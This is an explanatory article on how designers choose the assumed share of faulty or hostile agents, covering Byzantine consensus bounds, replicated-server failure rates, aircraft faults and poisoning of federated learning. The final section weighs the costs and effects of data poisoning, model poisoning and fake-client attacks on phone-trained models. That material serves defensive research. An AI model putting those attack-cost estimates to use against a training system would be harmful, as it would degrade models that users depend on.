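# Choosing the Adversary Fraction in Multi-Agent System Design: Worst-Case and Realistic Rates

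## Where the assumed fraction enters a design

The adversary fraction of a multi-agent system is the share of its participants that are faulty or under an attacker's control. Nobody knows it exactly in advance, so the designer has to assume a value. Suppose ten AI programs vote on whether to release a payment, a trusted program counts the votes, and the money goes out if at least six vote yes. The number of voters needed depends on how many the designer assumes are hostile. If the designer assumes one, three voters would have been enough, and the other seven mostly add expense. If the designer assumes four, the team needs at least nine voters. If the designer assumes five, no way of counting ten votes will help, because the hostile half can cancel out the honest half.

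The same question comes up for database servers, phones that train a shared model, relays in an anonymity network, and robots. An agent here is any participant that acts or reports on its own.

### Kinds of fault, and what to count

An agent that stops has a crash fault, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including telling one partner yes and another no. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A Byzantine fault can occur without malice. In one of the paper's examples, a broken input unit sends a marginal signal that some processors read as a 0 and others as a 1, which is as bad for the processors as a deliberate lie.

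Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, thought that most applications could make the milder assumption that a failed component halts and the others can detect it. He reserved the assumption of Byzantine faults for life-critical systems. That advice fits broken hardware better than attackers, since someone who has taken over an agent has little reason to make it stop.

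One party may also cast many votes by running many apparent participants, known as Sybil identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. If each bad party presents g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad parties. For example, if a system tolerates one bad identity in three and each bad party presents ten, it tolerates only one bad party in thirty.

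Some systems therefore weight participants by their resources instead of counting them equally. A miner's influence depends on its computing power and a relay's on its bandwidth, so splitting one machine into ten identities gains nothing. An adversary who runs one relay in a hundred controls 1 per cent of the relays but could carry 20 per cent of the traffic, so an adversary fraction means little unless the design states what it is a fraction of.

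### One half

Here n is the number of agents and f̂ is the number of bad ones the designer allows for (also written f, t, m or b in the literature). If the honest agents all give the same answer, a majority vote returns that answer as long as they outnumber the bad ones, which requires n − f̂ > f̂, or n > 2f̂. Schneider gives the rule as 2f̂ + 1 replicas (copies of the same service). If components fail only by halting, he requires f̂ + 1, because any answer that arrives is correct and one surviving replica is enough.

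Copies of one deterministic program meet the condition that honest agents answer alike when they receive the same input, but agents that exercise judgement may not. With three hostile votes out of ten, the other seven can split four to three, and the hostile votes then decide the outcome. Lamport and colleagues accepted this because a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and in that case, they argued, neither outcome counts as a bad one. This may be fair for a choice between attack and retreat, but it is less reassuring when the hostile votes release a payment.

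### One third

The vote so far had a counter that everyone trusts. If the ten agents instead have to settle the decision by sending each other messages, and the network can delay or lose some of those messages, the limit on the adversary fraction drops from a half to a third. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), which presents a design for replicated servers on the open internet, explains why.

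Up to f̂ agents may never reply, so an agent must be ready to act once it has heard from n − f̂. But the silent agents may be honest and merely slow, and all f̂ bad agents may be among those that replied. That leaves n − 2f̂ honest replies, which must outnumber the f̂ bad ones. So n − 2f̂ > f̂, which means n must be at least 3f̂ + 1.

The same bound follows from how groups overlap. Any two groups of n − f̂ agents share at least n − 2f̂ members. If they share more than f̂ members, at least one of those is honest. An honest agent does not back conflicting decisions, so the two groups cannot reach them. With ten agents and f̂ = 3, each group has seven members and the two share at least four, so at least one of them is honest. With f̂ = 4, each group has six members and the two may share only two. If both shared members are hostile, they can tell one group yes and the other no, and the groups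 can reach conflicting decisions.

The one-third limit is older than this derivation and first arose under different conditions. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that n ≥ 3f̂ + 1 is both necessary and sufficient when the network delivers every message but agents can misreport what others told them. Lamport recalled in a later note on the paper that, until then, people generally assumed three processors could cope with one faulty one.

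The 1982 paper uses a short story to show why three participants cannot tolerate one traitor. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. The first lieutenant received "attack", but the second reports "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The first lieutenant cannot tell which, and because the commander may be loyal, he must attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey whatever order he received. A treacherous commander can therefore divide two loyal lieutenants by sending "attack" to one and "retreat" to the other. Lamport and colleagues warn readers not to trust informal reasoning of this kind and refer them to the 1980 paper for the rigorous proof.

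The impossibility result for three generals with one traitor extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let nine generals reach agreement when three of them were traitors. Three generals could then use that method, each playing the parts of three of the nine. One traitor among the three would control three parts, which the method tolerates, so the three generals could reach agreement despite a traitor. That contradicts the impossibility result. Ten generals can reach agreement when three of them are traitors, and the 1982 paper gives a procedure for it.

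The one-third bound still applies when agreement only has to be approximate. Lamport and colleagues show this for generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of one another. *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015) cites a proof by Karlin and Yao that the bound is also tight for randomized methods.

Signatures do help, under some conditions. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, the two lieutenants can show each other what they received and catch the commander out. On a network with known delays the loyal generals can then agree on the commander's order however many traitors there are. Once delays are uncertain, the advantage disappears. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out the limits case by case. Applied to ten agents, their results give the largest number of faulty agents that any protocol can survive:

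| Kind of fault | Messages arrive within a known time | The time bound is unknown, or holds only eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number | 4 (n ≥ 2f̂ + 1) |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number | 3 (n ≥ 3f̂ + 1) |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3 (n ≥ 3f̂ + 1) | 3 (n ≥ 3f̂ + 1) |

With no bound on delays, no deterministic protocol tolerates even one crash. The "any number" entries also depend on the task. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (2018) distinguishes two tasks on a network with known delays and signatures. If one designated sender distributes a value, the rest can agree on it with up to n − 1 corrupt agents. If every agent starts with its own value and the group must settle on one, the corrupt agents must be a minority.

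The one-third limit therefore applies to a particular problem in a particular kind of network. Lamport complains in his note that designers use 3f̂ + 1 processors where 2f̂ + 1 with signatures would do. He thinks they rule out signatures as too expensive because they have in mind signatures that resist an intelligent forger, when something much simpler would protect against random malfunction.

These impossibility results all prove that beyond a certain number of bad agents, no method can keep its guarantee against the worst behaviour those agents could choose. None of the proofs uses data on how often agents break or attackers take them over, so the one-third limit would be the same if only one server in a million ever misbehaved.

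### The limit, the assumption and the actual number

Three numbers are easy to confuse here. The tolerance limit is the largest adversary fraction at which a given method can still keep its guarantee, and it follows mathematically from the task, the network and the kind of fault. The designer chooses the assumed number, f̂. The actual number, f, is how many agents are bad while the system runs, and it may change from day to day. For the ten voters, the limit is four, the designer may have assumed two, and the actual number may be zero on most days.

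*Make Every Word Count* (Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman, 2022) distinguishes the assumed number of failures, t, from the number that occur in a given run, f, where 0 ≤ f ≤ t. The assumed number is set as high as the limit allows, so a system has n = 2t + 1 processes. Communication in the paper's broadcast algorithm grows in proportion to n(f + 1), so a run with few failures needs less communication even though the system is designed to tolerate t.

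The guarantee holds as long as f does not exceed f̂. If f exceeds f̂, Schneider points out that the system might still work correctly, but no one can promise that it will. If the designer picks an f̂ above the limit, the system has no guarantee from the start.

The choice of f̂ affects how many servers to buy. It also affects how the servers and clients communicate. In Castro and Liskov's design, a client waits for f̂ + 1 matching replies, so that at least one comes from an honest server. Lamport and colleagues' procedure for unsigned messages needs more messages as f̂ rises. By their formula, one order among ten generals takes up to 72 messages if one may be a traitor and up to 3,024 if three may be.

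In systems that average numbers, f̂ sets how much data is discarded. In *Finite-time Guarantees for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed State Estimation with Noisy Measurements* (Su and Shahrampour, 2018), a network of agents estimates an unknown quantity from noisy local measurements. Each agent sorts the values it holds, drops the f̂ largest and the f̂ smallest, and averages the rest. This trimmed mean is a robust aggregation rule, a way of combining reports that limits the influence of outliers. With ten values, the average uses eight if f̂ = 1 and four if f̂ = 3. If every agent is honest, the six values discarded at f̂ = 3 are good measurements, but setting f̂ too low can leave false values in the average.

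A design cannot always leave the number out either. *Knowledge Connectivity Requirements for Solving BFT Consensus with Unknown Participants* (2024) deals with networks whose members do not all know of one another and must first find the core group that will decide. The earlier algorithm it examines uses f̂ for this one step. Without f̂, the search may never end, or several groups may each conclude that they are the core and decide separately.

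A single figure for f̂ also leaves out time. The limits apply to agents that are bad at the same time. Castro's doctoral thesis, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, shows that if operators keep restoring servers to a clean state, the system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the servers fail within one short window. An attacker who takes over one agent a month controls all ten within a year if nobody repairs them, but only about one at a time if each is restored every month. A designer therefore needs both the share of agents compromised at one moment and the compromise rate, which is how many agents are compromised per unit of time.

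The size of the group also matters. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) argues that robustness depends more on the absolute number of failures a system can withstand than on the fraction. A system of 3,001 nodes that tolerates 1,000 faults has the better fraction, yet it may be easier to corrupt than one of 10,000 nodes that tolerates 2,000. This is right if the attacker has to work for each node separately, but doubtful if the nodes run the same software, because one flaw may then let the attacker take over all of them, a case of correlated compromise. Castro and Liskov explicitly assume independent failures, and say that making this true under attack would require each server to have a different implementation of the service and the operating system, a different root password and a different administrator. Ten copies of one AI program fall far short of that.

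### Where designers get the figure

Powell, in slides for the 2004 DISC conference on distributed computing, defines the coverage of a fault assumption as the probability that it holds, and ranks assumptions by the rule that if one implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true. "At most one of the ten is bad" implies "at most three are bad", so the larger f̂ always has at least the coverage of the smaller. This is a reasonable argument for choosing the largest f̂ the limit permits, but how much coverage increases by allowing for two more bad agents depends on how often agents go bad.

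Designers arrive at a figure in four ways. Many take the protocol's limit, as Castro and Liskov do when they fix the number of servers at exactly 3f̂ + 1 on the ground that any more would slow the system without making it more resilient. Others follow earlier papers. Su and Shahrampour, for instance, treat the number as common knowledge among the agents because that is a standard assumption in the literature. A designer can also estimate what an attack costs and how many agents or identities an opponent could afford, as Douceur's argument about resources suggests. Finally, a designer can consult failure records. Schneider described this in 1990 as the typical method, but Frank, Giridharan and colleagues (2026) now argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that a fixed threshold is too crude a summary of such records.

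## Replicated servers: a fixed fault limit against measured failure rates

An online shop that keeps its records on one server has to close when that server breaks. Replication avoids this by keeping the same records on several servers, which all carry out the same requests in the same order. A consensus protocol determines that order. One server, the leader, proposes the next request, which becomes final once enough servers confirm that they have stored it. Any group large enough to confirm a request is a quorum. If the leader stops responding, a quorum chooses a new one.

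A replicated service is safe if its working servers never disagree about which requests are final, and live if every new request eventually becomes final. A shop cannot take orders while its service is not live, and it may sell the same item twice if the service is not safe.

A system needs 2f̂ + 1 servers to survive f̂ crashes and 3f̂ + 1 to survive f̂ Byzantine faults, by the overlap argument above. Surviving one fault therefore takes three servers if it is a crash and four if it is Byzantine, and surviving three faults takes seven or ten. Byzantine faults also require an extra step to check that the leader has not proposed different requests to different servers. In PBFT (Castro and Liskov, 1999), the servers do this by all sending messages to one another, so doubling the number of servers roughly quadruples the number of messages. Other protocols need fewer messages but more rounds. *Probabilistic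 Byzantine Fault Tolerance (Extended Version)* (2024) describes a protocol that avoids both PBFT's high message count and the extra rounds, because it promises safety and liveness only with high probability. With n servers, its message count grows as n√n instead of n², and its traffic can be about 20 per cent of PBFT's.

### Putting a probability on the fault limit

Frank and colleagues object that a fixed fault limit f̂ treats all servers alike, although an old disk is more likely to fail than a new one and a server is more likely to fail just after a software update. They also object that it makes the guarantee look absolute. With f̂ = 1, the guarantee holds only while at most one server is faulty, and there is always some chance that two are. Storage companies already advertise their reliability as a probability, and Frank and colleagues want the same for consensus protocols.

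They give every server the same constant probability of failing, assume that failures are independent, and leave out repairs and replacements. They then list every combination of working and failed servers, check whether the protocol is safe and live in each, and add up the probabilities of the combinations that pass.

PBFT on four servers tolerates one bad server, so it works if none or one of them fails. If each server fails with probability 1 per cent, the chance of no failure is 0.99⁴, or 0.960596, and the chance of exactly one is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³, or 0.038812. These add up to 0.999408, the 99.94 per cent that Frank and colleagues report. Powell calls this probability the coverage of the assumption, here that at most one server is bad. The chance that two or more servers fail is the remainder, about 1 in 1,700.

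Their results for larger PBFT systems, again at 1 per cent, are less predictable:

| Servers | Quorum | Safe with up to | Live with up to | Probability safe | Probability live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 bad | 1 bad | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 bad | 1 bad | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 bad | 2 bad | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 8 | 6 | 3 bad | 2 bad | 99.99993% | 99.995% |

Adding a fifth server to a four-server PBFT system makes it up to 60 times less likely to become unsafe, even though the usual 3f̂ + 1 rule gives f̂ = 1 for both sizes. With five servers, a quorum has four members, so any two quorums share at least three. Even if two of those three are bad, the remaining honest server prevents a conflicting decision. However, two silent servers are enough to stop the service, and two failures are more likely among five servers than among four.

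Five servers are even safer than seven. Both systems become unsafe only when three servers are bad, but there are 10 ways to pick three servers out of five and 35 ways to pick three out of seven. The seven-server system costs 40 per cent more to run but stalls about 29 times less often, so it is the better purchase for someone who mainly fears an outage. A single f̂ does not show this trade-off between the risk of wrong answers and the risk of an outage.

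Raft is a popular protocol that handles crashes only. The same calculation gives the probability that it is both safe and live:

| Servers | 1% fail | 2% fail | 4% fail | 8% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.97% | 99.88% | 99.53% | 98.18% |
| 5 | 99.9990% | 99.992% | 99.94% | 99.55% |
| 7 | 99.99997% | 99.9995% | 99.992% | 99.88% |
| 9 | 99.999998% | 99.99996% | 99.9988% | 99.97% |

Under Frank and colleagues' conditions, crashes can never make Raft unsafe, because its quorums always overlap. The remaining 0.03 per cent for three servers is therefore the chance that two are down and the service stops. Nine servers that each fail with probability 8 per cent are as reliable as three at 1 per cent. If the less reliable servers cost a tenth as much each, the nine together cost less than a third as much as the three.

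Knowing which machines are weak also helps. Seven servers with an 8 per cent failure rate reach 99.88 per cent reliability. Replacing three of them with servers with a 1 per cent rate raises this only to 99.98 per cent, because Raft may store a request on the four weak machines alone. Requiring every quorum to include a reliable server would raise the data's probability of survival to 99.994 per cent.

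Frank and colleagues also think that many quorums are larger than necessary. In a PBFT system of 100 servers, 34 must request a new leader before the others join in, which guarantees that at least one of the 34 is honest. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, five servers picked at random would include an honest one with probability 0.9999999999. Randomly drawn committees rely on the same reasoning, which holds only if an attacker cannot influence the draw.

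### What the measured rates are rates of

These percentages are only as accurate as the failure probability used to calculate them. Frank and colleagues put ordinary server failures at 4 per cent a year, without citing a source, and silent miscomputation by processors at roughly 0.01 per cent at Google. Silent miscomputation, in which a processor returns a wrong result with no error signal, is a Byzantine fault in the sense used here. On these figures, crashes are hundreds of times more common than silent miscomputation.

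The two figures measure different things, however. The 4 per cent is a rate per year. If operators notice a dead server and replace it within a day, only about 0.011 per cent of servers are down at any moment, and the chance that two out of three are down together is about 4 in 100 million. The 4 per cent column in the Raft table gives 0.47 per cent for the same event, which would be right if nobody repaired the three servers for a year. A processor that miscomputes does not visibly fail, so it can stay in service for months. The share of bad processors at any moment may then be close to the share that ever go bad.

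The 0.01 per cent is hard to trace, and Frank and colleagues do not state what it is a share of. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines, which was similar to Facebook's experience. A core is one of a chip's processing units, and a mercurial core occasionally computes wrongly because of a small manufacturing defect. Google withheld exact rates for business reasons, but a few per several thousand is close to 0.1 per cent of machines, or a few thousandths of a per cent of cores, since a server has dozens of them. The 0.01 per cent lies somewhere between the two.

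Google has since published much better data. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 chips per million, or 0.1 per cent, silently corrupt data, which is ten times the older figure. The count ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, with no clear improvement in newer generations. They call these counts a lower bound because their tests miss some bad chips. Counting defects of every kind, manufacturers' tests miss about 5,000 defective chips per million, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500 at most.

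A defective chip produces wrong outputs only occasionally. In Google's tests, the median defective chip produced 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Finding these chips also takes time. On one widely used server platform, testing before deployment caught only 12 per cent of the defective machines. Checks inside critical software found another 10 per cent that every other method had missed.

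At Google's new estimate of 0.1 per cent, and with one chip per server, a company that runs a thousand three-server Raft clusters should expect about three of them to contain a chip that silently corrupts data. Raft has no defence against such a chip if the error reaches the protocol's messages. A four-server PBFT system tolerates one bad server, and the chance of two or more being bad is about 6 in a million. The PBFT table above shows a risk of 592 in a million because it assumes that 1 per cent of servers are Byzantine, ten times Google's estimate. For hardware faults, the measured rates therefore support preparing for one faulty server, but give much less reason to prepare for a third of the servers being faulty.

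Castro and Liskov built PBFT only partly because of hardware faults. They also expected Byzantine faults to matter more in future because malicious attacks and software errors were becoming more common, and Google's chip counts provide no evidence about either.

### Separate limits for silence and for wrong answers

If crashes are common and wrong answers rare, a designer can set a limit for each. Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009), in *UpRight Cluster Services*, built a software library on this idea. They distinguish omission failures, in which a server fails to send something it should, from commission failures, in which it sends something it should not. The designer then picks two numbers. The service stays up despite u failures in total, and it stays right despite r commission failures. This takes

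2u + r + 1

servers. With r = 0 the formula gives the 2f̂ + 1 of a crash-only system, and with r = u it gives the full Byzantine 3f̂ + 1. A designer who wants to survive two failures needs five servers if both are crashes, six if one of them may be a commission failure, and seven if both may be. Only u + r + 1 of the servers have to run the application itself, which makes four of the six. The others just help to settle the order of requests.

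At Google's rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of five servers has a bad chip is about 1 in 200, and a crash-only protocol has no protection against it. With six servers and r = 1, the service is at risk only if at least two have bad chips, a chance of about 1 in 67,000. With seven servers and r = 2, it takes at least three, a chance of about 1 in 29 million. These odds overstate the danger, since a bad chip may never err in a way that affects the service. For most operators, the sixth server looks worth its cost and the seventh looks hard to justify.

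The protection also slows the service. Clement and colleagues converted two widely used programs, the coordination service ZooKeeper and the file system HDFS. ZooKeeper's throughput fell from 15,645 to 10,823 operations a second on a workload of mostly reads. HDFS lost about 30 per cent of its write speed and 4 per cent of its read speed. In tests of the ordering protocol alone, with u = 1, raising r from 0 to 1 cut peak throughput from about 11,100 small requests a second to 5,100.

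Mitra and colleagues consider Byzantine fault tolerance too expensive for ordinary data-centre hardware and would rather find and remove the bad chips. That is reasonable for most of a data centre's work. A coordination service is different because a whole cluster depends on it and it needs only a handful of machines.

### Aircraft control

Aircraft designers have a much stronger case for assuming Byzantine faults. SIFT, an experimental flight computer developed for NASA, was required to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour on a ten-hour flight (Siewiorek and Swarz, 1998). Designers cannot tell from experience whether a given fault is that rare. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll estimates that an engineer halfway through a career has under 5,000 hours of hands-on time with real systems. If such an engineer calls a fault impossible, the judgment rests only on not having seen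 it in those hours, while the requirement allows less than one failure per billion hours on average.

Driscoll's main example of a Byzantine fault comes from the space shuttle. On 13 May 2008, while a shuttle was loading fuel for mission STS-124, one of its four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with all the others. During troubleshooting, the last two also began to disagree with each other, so no two of the four agreed. All four computers were working correctly. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that sent them data over a shared cable. NASA's *Test Stories* explains that the crack made the diode act as a capacitor, which weakened some bits in the signal. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so some registered a bit that others missed. As the crack widened, more receivers missed bits.

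Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, and NASA notes that the shuttle would have coped if its fault-handling software had allowed for one. But the software treated disagreement as a sign that a computer had failed. Years earlier, a technician in a laboratory had fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a data cable, which split the four computers into two disagreeing pairs. In a separate experiment, researchers bombarded the controller chip of a data network for cars and aircraft with heavy ions. Some of the damaged chips began transmitting slightly too early. Chips with fast clocks accepted those messages and chips with slow clocks rejected them, so the network split into two groups that could not communicate with each other.

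Airliners have had such faults in service. In 2003, Driscoll and three colleagues described a series of incidents that nearly grounded a large fly-by-wire type. Daniels (2024), in *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, sees a variant of the generals' problem in an incident where a thrust reverser stayed deployed on one engine as the crew broke off a landing. The aircraft veered left and lifted off just before the edge of the runway. A message to a system-safety mailing list, *A real-world Byzantine failure*, puts an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei in the same class. All three primary flight control computers shut down, and the aircraft stopped 30 feet short of the end of the runway.

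None of these cases yields a rate, because nobody knows how many similar faults went unrecorded. Driscoll says that about 90 per cent of faults are transient and the unit passes on retest, and that engineers rarely publish on a fault they have seen once. But Google's figures give a rough idea of scale. If one chip in a thousand is bad and a bad one errs about once in 1,200 hours, a randomly chosen chip produces a wrong output about once in 1.2 million hours, some 800 times the rate the SIFT requirement allows for the whole system. Flight computers use other chips in other conditions, so the comparison is loose, but a designer could not dismiss a wrong output as too rare to matter. The chance of two independent wrong outputs from four chips in the same hour would be about 4 in a trillion, far below the limit. The aircraft record therefore justifies assuming the stricter kind of fault, but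 does not by itself justify assuming a large number of them.

### Failures that come together

All the calculations so far multiply probabilities, which is valid only if servers fail independently. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that servers often do not. Failures cluster around software updates, sudden changes in workload and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and disks that share heat or vibration tend to fail in similar ways. They call modelling correlated failures an open challenge and note that the Markov models reliability engineers normally use cannot capture this dependence.

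Even a small correlation between failures can outweigh the differences shown in the tables. Suppose that, besides the independent failures, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a faulty update disables every server at once. Three Raft servers with a 1 per cent failure rate then drop from 99.97 to 99.87 per cent. Nine such servers drop from 99.999998 to just under 99.9 per cent, and adding more servers cannot raise the figure above 99.9. This most weakens the advice to buy nine cheap machines in place of three good ones. The cheap machines Frank and colleagues have in mind are spot instances, spare cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice, and a provider that runs short of capacity may take back many at once.

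Some common causes can be remedied without changing f̂. PBFT keeps its state in memory and relies on uninterruptible power supplies, so a power cut that reaches every server can destroy records it had treated as final. Clement and colleagues' UpRight writes its decisions to disk first, so the service can recover even if all its machines crash together. Software bugs are harder to remedy. Writing several versions of the service, so that no bug affects more than a third of Castro and Liskov's servers, helps only in part, because programmers tend to make the same mistakes in the same difficult places. *Visigoth Fault Tolerance*, by Porto, Leitão and colleagues, offers a model for data centres that separates non-malicious arbitrary faults from correlated attacks, so that a designer can allow for the first without having to allow for the second.

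Clement and colleagues defend a small r on similar grounds. They argue that tolerating one or a few unrelated commission failures will usually be enough, and that when it isn't, there may be no feasible way to tolerate the failures that occur, such as those caused by a bug that gives an intruder control of every replica. If they are right, raising f̂ from one server to a third of them protects mainly against an attacker who can break into several machines but not all of them. Such an attacker is plausible when different organisations run the servers on different software, but much less plausible when one company runs identical copies in one building.

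## Training a model on phones: 25 per cent or 0.01 per cent compromised

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word has to learn from what people type, which most people would rather not send to a company. Federated learning trains the keyboard's model without collecting that text. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the phones, known as clients. Each phone adjusts the model to fit its own data and sends back only the adjustment, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's keyboard Gboard, Apple's Siri and small-business credit ratings at the Chinese bank WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

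The server never sees the data behind an update, so it cannot easily tell an honest update from a harmful one. Submitting harmful updates on purpose is called poisoning, and untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse for everyone. In data poisoning, the attacker gives the phone false data, such as wrongly labelled pictures, and the genuine app computes a bad update from that data. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the phone and writes the update directly, which can do more damage per phone but requires much deeper control of the phone.

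### A quarter of a billion phones

Researchers studying untargeted poisoning used to assume that the attacker held between 20 and 50 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that nobody could compromise so many. Leading attack papers allowed for up to 25 per cent, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The earlier papers also simulated only 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round, whereas a real server picks a small fraction of a very large population.

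Shejwalkar and colleagues instead proposed rates of at most 0.1 per cent for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for model poisoning. For Gboard, those limits would still mean a million compromised phones for data poisoning and 100,000 for model poisoning.

Shejwalkar and colleagues took both figures from surveys of federated learning and from discussions among experts, including a Google workshop in 2020, not from a count of infected phones. They defended the figures by reasoning about what an attack would cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and root them, removing the restrictions that stop a user from altering the system. The attacker could also pay for access to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the target app. At $25 each,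 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion and 100,000 phones $2.5 million.

They add that an attacker with this much access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. This is a weak reason to expect no attack, since they also suggest that a company might poison a competitor's model. They argue more convincingly that someone able to compromise a double-digit percentage of clients, such as an insider at the app's maker, could probably control the server as well, and no way of combining updates protects against that.

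Two of the four authors worked at Google Research, so they were well placed to know how production systems work. But Google also makes the keyboard that is the main example, which is one more reason to compare the estimate with measurements.

### How much damage so few phones can do

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the proposed fractions on three public data sets, which they divided among 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients. With plain averaging and no defence, the model's accuracy changed as follows:

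| Data set | Clients | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures are from the paper's introduction. The results section gives different ones for FEMNIST, where data poisoning lowers accuracy by about 5 points from a starting 82.3 per cent and model poisoning lowers it by about 2. It is therefore unclear whether model poisoning at 0.01 per cent lowers accuracy by 2 points or 10. FEMNIST is also the only one of the three datasets large enough for 0.01 per cent of its clients to be at least one client. In FEMNIST, it is three.

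Earlier papers argued that a single compromised client is enough to stop a model from learning anything if the server simply averages the clients' updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues agree that this happens once the server picks such a client, because a manipulated update can be large enough to swamp all the others. Their model still learns because the server seldom picks a compromised client. On FEMNIST, the server chose 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so with 0.01 per cent of clients compromised, about one round in 200 included an attacker.

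That protection shrinks as rounds get larger. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that a production system may use up to 5,000 phones a round, and at that size about 39 per cent of rounds would include at least one compromised phone. They report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so the table would not show a collapse late in training. Their conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust in practice is hard to accept for a system as large as Gboard.

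The evidence for defences that need little computation is much better. Norm bounding scales down any update larger than a set limit before averaging, so no single phone can dominate the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared it with two rules that need more computation, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates that lie closest to one another. At the proposed fractions, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about 1 point under any of the three rules. With 1 per cent of clients compromised, the loss still stayed below 1 point in most settings. In a longer test, with 5,000 rounds of model poisoning at 0.1 per cent, accuracy fell by up to 5 points under norm bounding but did not fall under the other two rules.

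Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 phones, while norm bounding measures each update once. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean also need f̂ as an input, whereas norm bounding needs only a length limit. Some robust rules lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Krum, which keeps a single update and discards the rest, reached 46.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10 in a system where plain averaging and norm bounding both reached 86.6 per cent.

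The app can prevent most of the damage from data poisoning even more simply, by limiting how much data each phone may use. In the strongest attacks on FEMNIST, each compromised phone trained on 20,000 false examples, while an honest phone had only about 20 examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with a limit of 100 times the average, the damage was negligible even when 10 per cent of clients were compromised.

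None of these percentages apply to a federation of ten hospitals, where one compromised hospital is already 10 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical there because an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally maintained network throughout training, or persuade a member to break its contract.

### Phones that do not exist

The cost argument assumes that every client is a real phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator keeps out Sybil identities, and they argue that an operator who lets in millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning.

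In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) look at systems that cannot keep out fake clients. (Houmansadr co-wrote both papers.) They accept that Gboard and Siri can exclude them, but think that apps built on third-party software may not be able to. If an app can't, an attacker can run many imitation phones on one computer.

To compare costs, they assume that a hijacked device sells for $1 and that 1 per cent of such devices have the target app, with real data in it. A buyer cannot tell in advance which ones do. One genuine client therefore costs $100, because the attacker has to buy a hundred devices to find it, while a fake client costs $1. In one experiment, CIFAR10 was spread over 1,000 clients and the server took the median of the updates. The attacker held 10 per cent of the clients in each case:

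| Attacker's clients | Cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.05% |
| 112 fake | $112 | 49.04% |
| 1 compromised and 110 fake | $111 | 33.53% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 33.10% |

In the mixed attack, the attacker uses real data from the one compromised client to generate similar data for the fake clients. This attack does almost exactly as much damage as 100 compromised clients, for about a ninetieth of the price. The prices are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the ranking.

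A median has a tolerance limit of one half, but here accuracy fell by more than 40 points when an attacker controlled a tenth of the clients. Part of the reason is probably that honest phones hold different data and so send very different updates, which makes harmful ones harder to detect. Norm bounding was also inadequate at this fraction. With 112 fake clients and the tighter of two length limits, accuracy fell from 78.86 to 52.52 per cent. Norm bounding takes little computation and works at 1 per cent, but a designer needs some idea of the real fraction before choosing it.

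The cost of controlling a given percentage of the phones also depends on the size of the system. To make up 10 per cent of a system with a billion honest phones, an attacker would need about 111 million fake ones. These would cost $111 million at the same price, and the operator would almost certainly notice so many new clients. In a new app with a thousand users, an attacker could reach the same percentage for about $111.

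The two papers therefore disagree less than they appear to. A fraction of 0.01 per cent is plausible if the server can check that each client is a real phone running the real app, and 10 per cent if anyone can register.

### The fractions in use in 2026

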